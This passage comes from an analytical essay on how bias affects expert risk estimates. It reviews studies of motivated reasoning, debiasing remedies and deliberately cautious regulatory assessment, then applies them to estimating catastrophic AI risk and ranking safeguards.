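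Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy was almost exactly as strongly related to accuracy when the correct answer was unwelcome (a regression coefficient of 0.110) as when it was welcome (0.111). On gun control, the original topic, politics made less difference among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), although this contrast could be due to chance. This is the best single test of the claim that numeracy increases political bias, because it used the same numbers as the original experiment and twice as many people.

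The 9.3-point effect is evidence of bias, and it fell only to 8.1 points when the researchers allowed for people's prior beliefs about the topic. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018), a meta-analysis of partisan bias, found an average correlation of 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). An analyst with two opposed groups of experts should therefore be slow to assume that only one is biased.

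In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) measured accuracy and one-sidedness separately for each person. In two studies, with 556 and 1,198 British participants, everyone evaluated two fictitious data sets, one in which stricter regulations reduced carbon dioxide emissions and one in which they increased them. Anyone who thought both sets showed the same result must have misread at least one. More numerate people made this mistake less often, but numeracy did not affect how strongly people's answers followed their attitude to regulation. The paper also cites earlier studies with differing results, including two in which more numerate people were less one-sided.

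The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to calculate the percentages reduced the bias only slightly, but printing them in the table reduced it substantially. People may have guessed from their beliefs because they did not want to work through the problem. Motivated reasoning could also explain the improvement, since people find it harder to justify the answer they want when the percentages are in front of them.

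### Intelligence and myside bias

A different line of research also supports the claim that ability does not reduce the bias. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews experiments in which people evaluated or produced arguments without being told to set their opinions aside. More intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much more weakly related to the number of arguments they produced against their own position. The paper also covers 15 questions on which people's beliefs matched their circumstances or loyalties. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm from second-hand smoke. The more able participants were no less biased than the others on any of these questions.

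In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. When other students read that an American car was equally dangerous, only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. More intelligent students showed the same bias. However, the question was about policy, and the students may have cared more about American victims, so the result doesn't show that they estimated the two dangers differently.

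Intelligence does help when people know that they must ignore what they believe. In one task, participants must assume that everything people smoke is good for their health, and then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for their health. More intelligent people are better at setting aside what they know. Stanovich and colleagues suggest that more intelligent people can override their beliefs but are often no more likely than others to notice that they should.

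Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, and a narrow range tends to hide correlations. That limitation matters less for an expert panel, because its members' abilities probably vary little too. The weak link with intelligence also doesn't show that the bias is motivated. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, anchoring and base-rate neglect are also largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem, and people can show either bias without wanting a particular answer.

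Together, these studies provide good evidence that ability does not reliably reduce one-sided reasoning, but only weak evidence that ability increases it. *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between cognitive control and politically motivated reasoning as contested. For now, an analyst who chooses numerate experts can expect fewer arithmetic mistakes, but not necessarily greater impartiality.

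### Experts judging in their own field

Expertise differs from general ability, and professional training may teach people to ignore their sympathies in a particular kind of work. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 253 American judges, along with lawyers, law students and members of the public, cases that depended on the meaning of an unclear law. In one case, participants had to decide whether people who left water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. The researchers varied whom the water was for, so that different versions of the case would appeal to people with different outlooks.

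Members of the public tended to decide according to their outlooks, while the judges largely agreed with each other. But the judges were divided about risks outside the law, such as climate change, much as the public was. Their training or experience seems to have protected their legal judgments but not their opinions in general. The protection may therefore depend on how closely a question resembles an expert's daily work. Predicting how an AI system will score on next month's test is close to what many AI researchers do, but estimating the chance that AI will disempower humanity by 2070 is much further from it, and there is no equivalent of an appeal court to correct their estimates.

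Surveys show that scientists' views differ by employer, even on questions within their field. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, found that American toxicologists in industry took a more benign view of chemicals than those in universities and government. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, so they had room to interpret the evidence differently. A British survey of toxicologists a few years later found some similar differences, though they did not always match the employers' interests.

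Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear power and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the most dangerous waste, so this pattern would make sense if scientists tend to adopt their employers' positions.

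It would also make sense if scientists choose employers they already agree with. Suppose half of 100 newly trained toxicologists think that most chemicals are safe and half think that many are dangerous. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second go into industry, and the rest go to universities, the result is as follows:

| | Think most chemicals are safe | Think many are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
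| Industry | 35 | 15 |
| Universities | 15 | 35 |

A survey could find that 70% of industry toxicologists and 30% of academic toxicologists consider most chemicals safe, even if nobody had changed their mind. Companies may widen the gap by hiring people who agree with them, and dissenters may leave. Industry scientists may also have seen unpublished safety data, which could change their estimates without bias. Barke and Jenkins-Smith controlled for field of research, but this does not rule out any of these explanations.

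The experiment with forensic psychologists shows that randomly assigning experts to a side can change their judgments, so it is reasonable to suspect that employers influence experts too. But we can't tell from it how much of the difference in these surveys comes from influence and how much from selection. Excluding industry experts also wouldn't make a panel neutral. In the invented example, 70% of the remaining members would have believed from the start that many chemicals are dangerous.

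### When this would apply to AI researchers

Kahan and colleagues consider the conditions for identity-protective cognition rare. For example, Americans are not divided along group lines about whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is dangerous. The theory could apply to AI researchers only if they belonged to recognisable camps, their risk estimates signalled which camp they belonged to, and they faced social penalties for dissent.

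AI experts' opinions about risk fall into clusters, which is some evidence of camps, but people can reach similar conclusions without thinking of themselves as a group. Researchers could test whether estimates signal group membership by showing AI experts a stranger's probability of catastrophe and asking them to guess whom he works for and whose arguments he trusts. If the experts agreed on the answers, they would be inferring more from the number than his view of the evidence.

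An expert who changes an estimate could lose colleagues' trust, friendships or job opportunities. Carlsmith remarked that the people he talked to most were heavily selected for being concerned about AI. This shows that he expected them to affect his thinking, but not that they would have punished him for a lower estimate. An AI researcher may also belong to several groups with different views, such as her employer, her academic field and her friends, and one group may object to an estimate that another likes.

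The expert's incentives also differ from the refinery worker's. A false belief about the climate does him no harm because he can't influence the climate, whereas a regulator may act on her estimate. If she cares about the consequences, she has a reason to be accurate, though a mistake would still mostly harm other people.

Myside bias can occur without group loyalty or social pressure. A researcher who belongs to no camp, and whose colleagues would not mind if she changed her estimate, may still think of six reasons her current estimate is right and only one reason it is wrong.

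## Trials of remedies for biased judgment

Experts who think mostly of reasons for their estimates may need help finding reasons against them, so analysts ask them for counterexamples or ask how a forecast could turn out to be wrong. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend such prompts to counter overconfidence, availability bias and confirmation bias. In *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) conclude that considering the opposite can also compensate for anchoring.

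The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). One tested biased assimilation, the tendency to evaluate new evidence on a social issue in favour of the side one already supports. Asking participants to consider the opposite reduced this bias, but asking them to be unbiased did not. An expert who considered the opposite while reading a reassuring safety test might ask whether she would have found the test equally sound if the AI system had failed it. An instruction to be unbiased would only prompt her to try to be fair, which she probably thinks she does already.

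This is strong evidence against the claim that cognitive remedies fail whenever people care about the answer. People often want their side of a social issue to be right, so the remedy probably worked on some participants who felt that way. However, the experimenters did not assign anyone a side, so the bias could have come from prior beliefs alone. Participants also did not stand to lose money by changing their minds.

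The lawsuit experiments with the injured motorcyclist are closer to the situation of an expert with a stake in the outcome. In another version of these experiments, Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague asked students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award then came much closer together, and far fewer pairs failed to settle. The remedy must therefore have reduced the bias caused by the assigned roles, whether that bias came from wanting to win or from attending to one side's arguments.

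Considering the opposite could help whether an expert's bias is cognitive or motivational. It draws an inattentive expert's attention to facts she had overlooked, and it makes it harder for a motivated expert to justify the answer she wants. But an expert who is deliberately slanting her report may already know the objections, so considering them gives her no reason to stop.

### Forty minutes of training

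Before an elicitation, analysts usually hold a training session in which they explain the procedure and warn experts about biases such as overconfidence. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, methods for training people to be less overconfident have had limited success. In Block and Harper's study, for instance, students who received a written warning still gave ranges that were much too narrow.

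Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, had better results with a different bias. They recruited 71 contributors to a European country's national risk assessment, more than half of the country's national risk analysts, and 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. Valid responses from both before and after the training were available for 56 analysts and 116 students. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture on biases and a group exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

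Some of the test questions were modeled on another of Peter Wason's puzzles, the card selection task. In an invented example, an analyst checks the rule that every power plant built before 1980 has a flood wall. Each of four files shows the year a plant was built on one side and its flood protection on the other. The visible sides read "built in 1975", "built in 1995", "flood wall" and "no flood wall". She should turn over the first and the last, since only those plants could break the rule. People often turn over the file marked "flood wall" instead, although nothing on its other side could prove the rule wrong.

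Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that every answer showed confirmation bias. The analysts were less biased than the students, even on problems unrelated to risk, and both groups improved by about the same amount. The training did not eliminate the bias. The lowest average score in any condition was about 0.35 for analysts and 0.45 for students.

All participants received the training, so practice with the puzzles may explain some of the improvement. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions probably don't explain it, because half of the participants answered the sets in the opposite order. Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested people straight after the training, but they cite earlier research in which the benefits of such training carried over to decisions in the field.

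The larger limitation is that participants had nothing to gain from the flood wall rule being true, so the test doesn't show how experts look for evidence when they have a stake in the answer. Heerma van Voss and colleagues mention the American analysts who concluded too early that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An analyst could make that mistake because she searched badly or because she knew what her superiors wanted to hear, and the puzzles test only how well she searches.

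A person's score on these puzzles may also be a poor guide to how she handles other evidence. Scores on the risk problems and the general problems correlated at only 0.19, although the low reliability of some of the short tests would have reduced the correlation. An analyst who does well on a problem about flood walls might still be one-sided when she judges evidence about a company whose shares she owns.

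### The bias blind spot

Heerma van Voss and colleagues also measured the bias blind spot, people's tendency to notice bias less readily in their own judgments than in other people's. Participants compared themselves with the average person on a scale from −6 to 6, where a positive score meant they considered themselves less biased. Both groups averaged around one point or more, before and after training. The training reduced the blind spot slightly, and the analysts were no more aware of their own biases than the students.

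People who considered themselves relatively unbiased did no better on the puzzles. The correlation between self-ratings and puzzle scores was close to zero among both the 56 analysts and the 116 students, though the study could have missed a modest correlation in the smaller analyst group. Those whose confirmation bias fell most did not change their opinion of themselves any more than others did.

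The usual explanation is that people look for their own biases by introspection but judge other people by their behavior. Through introspection, they can observe the conclusion they reached but not the automatic associations that led to it. If the same is true of financial motives, asking a shareholder whether her shares influenced her estimate will not help much, because she could sincerely answer no even if they had.

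### Breaking up the question

Decomposition corrects errors such as base-rate neglect because the analyst does the calculation that people tend to get wrong. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite guidelines by MacGregor, who advises decomposing a quantity when it is very uncertain, using more than one decomposition, and having several people estimate each part.

If an expert wants a low answer, decomposition limits her bias to the extent that it replaces her opinion with data. Where there are no data, she can lower all six of Carlsmith's probabilities instead of a single estimate, and lowering each by a tenth reduces the final risk by 47%. If data could settle four of the six, she could lower only the other two, and the risk would fall by 19%. Decomposition made no significant difference in Byram's study of the computer stand.

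Analysts can reduce overprecision in experts' ranges by changing which number they ask for. They usually name a probability and ask the expert for a value, such as the number of cyberattacks that next year's total has a 75% chance of staying below. In the fixed value method, they name the value and ask for the probability, such as the chance of more than 110 attacks next year. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite experiments from 1978 and 2008 that found less overconfidence with fixed values.

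Suppose the evidence supports a bell curve centred on 100 attacks with a standard deviation of 20. The probability of more than 110 attacks is 31%. If the expert's hopes have moved the centre of her curve to 80, she will answer 7%. The analyst can recover a wide enough curve by asking about several values, but its centre will still be 20 attacks too low.

### Averaging and weighting

Averaging several experts' estimates reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 10%, each expert typically misses by 4 percentage points in a random direction, and a shared stake lowers every estimate by 3 points. Averaging more estimates reduces the random error, but the average still tends toward 7%.

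| Experts in the average | Random error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 2 points | 3 points | 3.6 points |
| 16 | 1 point | 3 points | 3.2 points |

The total is the square root of the sum of the two squares. Most of the benefit comes from the first few experts, and adding more cannot bring the error below 3 points.

A larger panel can also make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Four such experts will average about 7%, give or take 4 points, so the correct answer of 10% remains plausible. Sixteen will also average about 7%, but give or take only 2 points, so the analyst would probably rule out 10%.

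If half the experts had a stake in a high estimate and half had an equally strong stake in a low one, the two biases would cancel. Choosing experts with different views could have this effect, but the analyst seldom knows how strong the opposing biases are, and a panel with equal numbers on each side can still be biased.

An analyst can also give more weight to experts who have proved accurate. In the best-known version, Roger Cooke's classical model, experts give ranges for test quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts gain weight if their ranges contain the true values about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. This should reduce the influence of poorly informed or overconfident experts, although analysts disagree about how much it improves on a simple average.

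The test questions reveal the effect of a stake only if the expert has a stake in the answers to them. Suppose again that the evidence supports 10%. Two academics do moderately well on the test and estimate 8% and 14%. An engineer at an AI company does best, but her shares lead her to estimate 5%. The simple average is 9%. If the engineer gets 60% of the weight and each academic gets 20%, the weighted average is

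0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 8% + 0.2 × 14% = 7.4%

The engineer deserved her high score, but the weighting has also increased the influence of her shares.

The analyst could instead use test questions in which the engineer has a similar stake, such as how many security incidents her own company will report next quarter. That would be a better test, but the engineer would know the analyst would soon check her answers. Krizan and Windschitl's verifiability constraint suggests she would be less biased on these questions than in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen.

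### Students rating their own university

In the doctoral dissertation *Testing of methods for reducing motivational bias in multi-criteria decision analysis problems*, Kerr (2021) tested remedies on people who were meant to want a particular answer. Kerr first told engineering students at Mississippi State University that graduates of highly ranked universities had better careers and salaries, to make the students want their own university to do well. The students then compared it with three other universities they picked from a list. They chose four criteria, scored each university on them, and decided how much each criterion should count.

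One group saw figures from the US News university rankings after each answer and could then revise it. Another knew in advance that they would have to justify their answers. A third imagined being new students with no preference for any university. The control group received no remedy.

One of Kerr's measures was the share of all the points that a student gave to Mississippi State. He considered a share between 16.5% and 23.5% unbiased.

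| Remedy | Students | Median share given to own university | p-value compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 24.4% | – |
| Seeing the US News figures | 17 | 24.1% | 0.71 |
| Justifying answers | 14 | 26.3% | 0.13 |
| Imagining no preference | 16 | 23.7% | 0.54 |

Kerr excluded one student in the second group from the comparisons for giving Mississippi State the highest marks on everything and every other university the lowest. None of the differences was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level that Kerr used. Seeing the rankings rarely changed anyone's mind, and at most two of the remaining 16 students revised their answers at any step. Kerr claims that the debiasing framework he built from these results "has shown to reduce the bias" in the study, but the results do not support that claim.

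These results don't show that the remedies fail either. With about 15 students per group, the study had a good chance of detecting a remedy's effect only if it was at least roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The control group also had little bias to remove, because its median was barely above the unbiased range and its mean, 22.8%, was inside it.

Kerr acknowledges that he had to assume the students were motivated. Most of them said their university's ranking mattered to them, but they could not improve it by filling in a questionnaire. A student could also honestly give Mississippi State a larger share by choosing weaker universities to compare it with. A better experiment would have included students from elsewhere rating the same four universities, to show how much the Mississippi students favoured their own.

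### Whether motivated bias survives

In 2015, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found the testing of remedies for motivational bias "virtually unexplored", but they recommended using several experts, counterfactuals and decomposition against both motivational and cognitive biases. Later trials add little evidence on whether such remedies reduce motivational bias. The national risk analysts had no stake in their answers, and Kerr's students had almost none. Kerr modelled his questionnaire on a 2016 experiment by Ferretti and colleagues, which tested counterfactuals and hypothetical bets as remedies for overconfidence rather than motivational bias.

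Averaging estimates cannot remove a bias that they all share, as simple arithmetic shows. That bias also survives probability training and fixed values is mostly an inference. These remedies give people a better method, but someone with a stake can still apply it to biased inputs. Research on numeracy lends the inference some support, because more numerate people made fewer mistakes but were not reliably less one-sided.

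Some cognitive remedies, however, have reduced motivated bias. Listing the weaknesses of their own case brought the students in the lawsuit closer together. In Park and colleagues' obstacle race, asking who was more likely to win instead of who would win more than halved the effect of an assigned stake. Neither remedy rewarded participants for being impartial. Cognitive remedies may still have no effect when an expert knowingly reports a number she does not believe.

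Researchers could test training more directly by randomly assigning half of a group of experts to have a stake in a low estimate, then training half of those with a stake and half of those without. If training makes both groups more accurate but the experts with a stake still give lower estimates by the same margin, it has corrected only the errors that both groups make. If the margin shrinks, training has also reduced the motivated bias.

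## Deliberate caution and value judgments inside a probability

Deliberate conservatism means choosing assumptions or values that overstate a risk, as a precaution. American regulators have long done this when they estimate how likely chemicals are to cause cancer. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidelines that aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk instead of a best estimate. That year, in *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the agency arrived at such figures and argued that it should stop using them.

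### From mice to people

Scientists can rarely measure the cancer risk from a small exposure directly, so they usually give laboratory animals very large doses and then estimate what a much smaller dose might do to people. When the evidence doesn't settle how to do one of these steps, EPA uses a default assumption until someone makes a good enough case for another. The table shows some of the choices Nichols and Zeckhauser described.

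| Step | EPA's usual choice in 1986 | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tumours | Include benign tumours as well as malignant ones | Higher, by an amount that depends on the chemical |
| Choosing among animal tests | Use the most sensitive strain | Higher, especially after many tests |
| Converting a mouse's dose to a person's | Scale by the body's surface area instead of its weight | About 13 times higher |
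| Extrapolating to low doses | Assume that risk is proportional to dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times higher than under other models |
| Fitting the line to the data | Use the upper 95% confidence limit | Usually two or three times higher |
| Estimating the greatest individual exposure | Assume that someone spends a whole life at the most polluted spot | Higher, by an amount that depends on the site |

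Each choice has a reason. Some people may be as sensitive as the most sensitive mice, and no theory clearly favoured one low-dose model over the others. But nearly all the reasons led to a higher estimate of risk.

For harms other than cancer, toxicologists often use safety factors, which EPA (2004) calls uncertainty factors. They take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an experiment and divide it, commonly by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 50 milligrams a day, dividing by both factors gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams a day. People are unlikely to mistake this limit on exposure for the chance of harm. An upper-bound cancer risk is easier to misread because it looks like an ordinary probability.

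### Five cautious factors

Caution accumulates when an assessor multiplies cautious values together. Suppose a risk is the product of five independent quantities. The logarithm of each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, so its 95th percentile is about 3.7 times its median. An assessor who sets all five at their 95th percentiles gets

e^(5 × 1.645 × 0.8) ≈ 720

times the median risk. But all five quantities are very unlikely to be that high at once. The logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √5, or about 1.79, so its true 95th percentile is

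e^(1.645 × 1.79) ≈ 19

times the median. The assessor's figure lies near the 99.99th percentile. He meant to leave a 5% chance that the true risk was higher, and he has left a chance of about 1 in 8,500. To get the 95th percentile of the product, he should have set each quantity at about its 77th percentile.

This result assumes the five quantities are independent. If they rose and fell together perfectly, the 95th percentile of the product would be 720 times the median.

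Real assessments can vary just as widely. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts considered two alternatives for each of three assumptions. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could tell which combination of assumptions was right, but under its standard procedure, EPA would have used the highest estimate.

Adam Finkel, who served on a National Research Council committee that reviewed EPA's methods, thought critics exaggerated the problem. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel (1994) points out that the average of a skewed quantity lies above its median. In the example, the average risk is about five times the median, so an assessor who replaced every cautious value with its median would understate the expected risk by that factor.

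Finkel adds that when each quantity is uncertain by a factor of roughly 25 or more in either direction, its 95th percentile is no higher than its average, so multiplying several such values would not overstate the expected risk. With a standard deviation of 0.8, which corresponds to a factor of only 2.2, the cautious figure is about 145 times the expected risk. Compounding is therefore a serious problem for chains of moderately uncertain inputs, and a smaller one when assessors know almost nothing about any of them.

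### When caution changes the order of risks

Nichols and Zeckhauser object mainly that assessors exaggerate some risks more than others. If they exaggerated every risk equally, policymakers could still see which risks were largest. Suppose chemical A causes 2 cancers per 100,000 people and chemical B causes 1. If assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, they report 4 and 10. A regulator who relies on these estimates and bans B in favour of A doubles the actual risk.

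Following the same rules for every chemical does not prevent this. For instance, the rule of using the most sensitive animals makes a chemical look more dangerous the more often scientists test it. If test results vary only by chance, with the same spread as the quantities above, the highest of four results is typically about 2.2 times the result of a single test.

When EPA proposed a sharp reduction in lead in petrol in the 1980s, critics warned that it could increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency's estimates of the two risks were not comparable because it had been more cautious about benzene. For benzene, it had extrapolated from workers' exposures to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had observed near then-current levels, and its estimate of heart disease deaths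 covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the data on them were best. Lead's estimated risk was still so much larger that EPA tightened the limit. Further analysis also suggested that the change would reduce benzene emissions.

In this case, caution distorted the comparison but didn't change the decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a review that found that cancer regulations cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. Exaggerated estimates of cancer risk could help explain the difference, but so could the public's willingness to pay more to prevent cancer. They accept that it is an open question whether cautious assessments raise or lower the total risk to the public. Finkel saw little evidence that EPA's estimates were much higher than reasonable prudence required, since some of its other assumptions were neutral or too low.

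Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend giving policymakers the expected risk. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 10 in 100,000, the expected risk is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000

This is nearly twice the most likely figure and about a fifth of the upper bound. If people dread cancer more than other ways of dying, policymakers can give each cancer death more weight when they compare policies, without changing the estimate of its probability.

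### A belief and a planning figure

Finkel argues for caution because overestimating a risk wastes money, while underestimating it can lead to deaths, and he thinks the public and Congress prefer the first mistake. He compares a regulator to a traveller who doesn't know whether there will be a 20-minute queue at the airport. She allows time for the queue because arriving ten minutes early is much better than arriving ten minutes late.

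But the traveller can think a queue unlikely and still leave early. Likewise, an expert who advises an insurer on how much emergency help to book for next year's cyberattacks can think a large number of attacks unlikely and still advise booking enough help for it. She thinks the share of clients attacked is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 10%, so her probability that any particular client will be attacked is the average, 4%. The insurer loses $1 million for each percentage point of help it books and doesn't need, and $9 million for each point it falls short.

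| Share of clients the insurer plans for | Expected cost of booking too much | Expected cost of booking too little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.6 million | $14.4 million | $15 million |
| 4% | $1.2 million | $10.8 million | $12 million |
| 10% | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |

The expert's probability is 4%, but the insurer should plan for 10%. People may merge the two figures without noticing, which is one explanation for why people in experiments judge more severe outcomes to be more probable.

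The expert should write down both. If she records only 10% and labels it a probability, the insurer's pricing department will charge clients two and a half times the expected cost of an attack. A regulator who receives the figure and applies the same margin again will plan for 25%. Someone who loses more by overpreparing than by underpreparing needs a figure below 10%, but can't tell from the 10% what she believed. With her probabilities for all five rates, each user could choose a planning figure based on their own potential losses.

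Finkel gives a good reason for not reporting the central estimate alone. The safety margin should depend on how uncertain the estimate is, so a policymaker who multiplied every central estimate by the same margin would be far too cautious about some risks and not cautious enough about others. Finkel wanted assessors to report the whole range of uncertainty and to produce extra central estimates for ranking risks. He and his opponents disagreed mainly about which scientific model to use when nobody can say which is correct, and less about what to report.

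He also distinguishes the level of caution from its amount. The level is how unlikely the truth is to exceed the estimate, and the amount is how far the estimate exceeds the central one. A regulator can keep the level at the 95th percentile while research reduces the amount. In the example with five quantities, halving each standard deviation to 0.4 lowers the true 95th percentile from 19 to about 4.4 times the median. This gives industry a reason to pay for research. Opponents on the committee replied, in the same National Academies volume, that debating which cautious assumption to use was "a poor substitute" for finding and doing the research that would make such assumptions less necessary.

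### Can scientists leave values to others?

Separating beliefs from planning figures assumes that experts can estimate a probability without making value judgments. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" means the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

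Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. The same finding can also bear on many decisions with different consequences, so no single standard of evidence would suit all of them. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that 70% is correct. But having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a further claim about it. Jeffrey's answer works well for the insurer's expert.

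Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 by looking at decisions scientists make long before they report a result. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which tumours were malignant. Suppose 10 of 50 exposed rats clearly have malignant tumours and another 10 are borderline. A pathologist who counts every borderline case as malignant reports a rate of 40%, while one who counts none reports 20%. The first is more likely to raise a false alarm and the second to miss a real danger. An expert who later uses the published rate to estimate a probability may not know that the rate depends on how the pathologist chose to classify borderline cases.

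Scientists can apply Jeffrey's advice here too, by giving each borderline tumour a probability of being malignant. If each has a 50% chance, the expected rate is 30%, and a range of 20% to 40% would show readers how much the rate depends on how the slides are read. This is worth doing for choices that greatly affect the answer. But an assessment contains hundreds of smaller choices, and nobody could report a probability for all of them.

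Choosing between scientific models is harder still. Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that there is no objective way to decide how probable each low-dose model is, and they would ask several experts for subjective probabilities. Finkel's committee agreed that assessors should not report only an average when the risk is near zero under one theory and unacceptably high under another. The average would hide that further research might show which theory is right.

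Finkel goes further and argues that no single estimate is neutral. The most likely value gives the best chance of being exactly right, the median makes errors in either direction equally probable, and the mean also accounts for the size of the errors. Choosing among them is a value judgment when an expert forecasts a quantity, such as the cost of an accident, but not when the expert states the probability of a single event. If the expert is unsure which of several rates applies to the event, the rules of probability require the average of the rates, weighted by how likely each is.

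Official advice has tried to accommodate both sides. According to the National Academies, a 1983 committee held that assessors should describe the consequences of exposure "as accurately as possible", but recognised that nobody can entirely separate science from policy. Fifteen years later, risk analysts were still divided. In *Default and Inference Options*, Wilson (1998) explains that some wanted policymakers to set protective defaults that only substantial evidence could displace, while others wanted scientists to choose the defaults by consensus.

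### Is declared caution a bias?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify intentionally conservative assessments as motivationally biased because the undesirability of the harm influences the estimate. But the insurer's expert does not distort her estimate if she labels 4% as her probability and 10% as her planning figure. If she gave 10% as her probability, that would be reporting distortion, even if she meant well.

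In 1986 EPA said openly that it wanted an upper bound, but Nichols and Zeckhauser report that its administrators seldom learned the most likely estimate or the range of plausible ones, so they knew that a figure was cautious but not by how much. Some might then have discounted every estimate by guesswork. Finkel criticises EPA for implying that its estimates were 95th percentiles when they combined several 95th-percentile inputs and could be more extreme. He calls this unintended excess of caution misestimation, to distinguish it from prudence. An assessor who aims for the 95th percentile and reaches the 99.99th has made a mathematical mistake, even if he chose every input on purpose.

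Declared caution is much easier to undo than wishful thinking. If the assessor has recorded that he set all five quantities at their 95th percentiles, an analyst can quickly recalculate the result without having to change his mind. However, a policy of caution can hide another motive. An expert who wants a chemical banned could choose the most alarming assumption each time and call it prudent.

In her later work, Douglas accepts that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not that they can take the place of evidence. On this view, a pathologist may count borderline tumours because missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm, but not because she dislikes the manufacturer. The principle is sound, but the reported figure will be 40% in either case, so a reviewer can learn more by checking whether the pathologist treats borderline slides the same way when they come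 from another company.

### Upper bounds for AI risk

Analysts of AI risk face the same choice between best estimates and upper bounds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on how the estimate will be used. Setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. For prioritizing mitigations, lower-bound estimates, or estimates that get only the direction right, may be enough.

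If a cautious analyst moves each of Carlsmith's six probabilities halfway to 100%, their product rises from 5.1% to about 29%. A regulator that forbids systems with a risk above 10% would allow a system under the first estimate and forbid it under the second, so the regulator has to say in advance which kind of estimate the limit refers to. If the other probabilities stay the same, a safeguard that halves the third probability would halve either estimate, and one that cuts the fifth by a quarter would reduce either estimate by a quarter.

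| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5.1% | 29% |
| Safeguard at the third step | 2.6% | 15% |
| Safeguard at the fifth step | 3.9% | 22% |

The first safeguard is better in both columns, because halving any probability in a chain halves the final risk. An analyst can therefore rank these safeguards without knowing whether the risk is 5% or 29%. Such rankings are less reliable when safeguards address different risks. If one team estimates the risk of cyberattacks cautiously and another gives its best estimate for biological weapons, the regulator could spend money on the smaller risk, as with chemicals A and B.

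Cautious inputs also don't guarantee an upper bound on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give lower bounds because they leave out scenarios. For the scenarios a model includes, an analyst can find an upper figure without asking experts to exaggerate. SaferAI's procedure produces a spread of simulated risks, and the analyst should take the 95th percentile of that spread. Multiplying the experts' highest values together would repeat the assessor's mistake. But if the simulation draws the quantities independently when they rise together in reality, the 95th percentile will be too low.

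## Choices of model structure and scope that move the answer

A risk estimate can be too low even if every expert reports exactly what she believes. Suppose a harm can come about through three independent pathways, with yearly probabilities of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.4%. The probability that at least one of them happens in a year is

1 − 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.996 ≈ 1.2%

An analyst who models only the first pathway gets 0.5%. This estimate is wrong because the analyst didn't ask the expert about any other pathway. A reviewer who checked the expert's reasoning would find nothing wrong with it, because the expert correctly answered the question the analyst asked.

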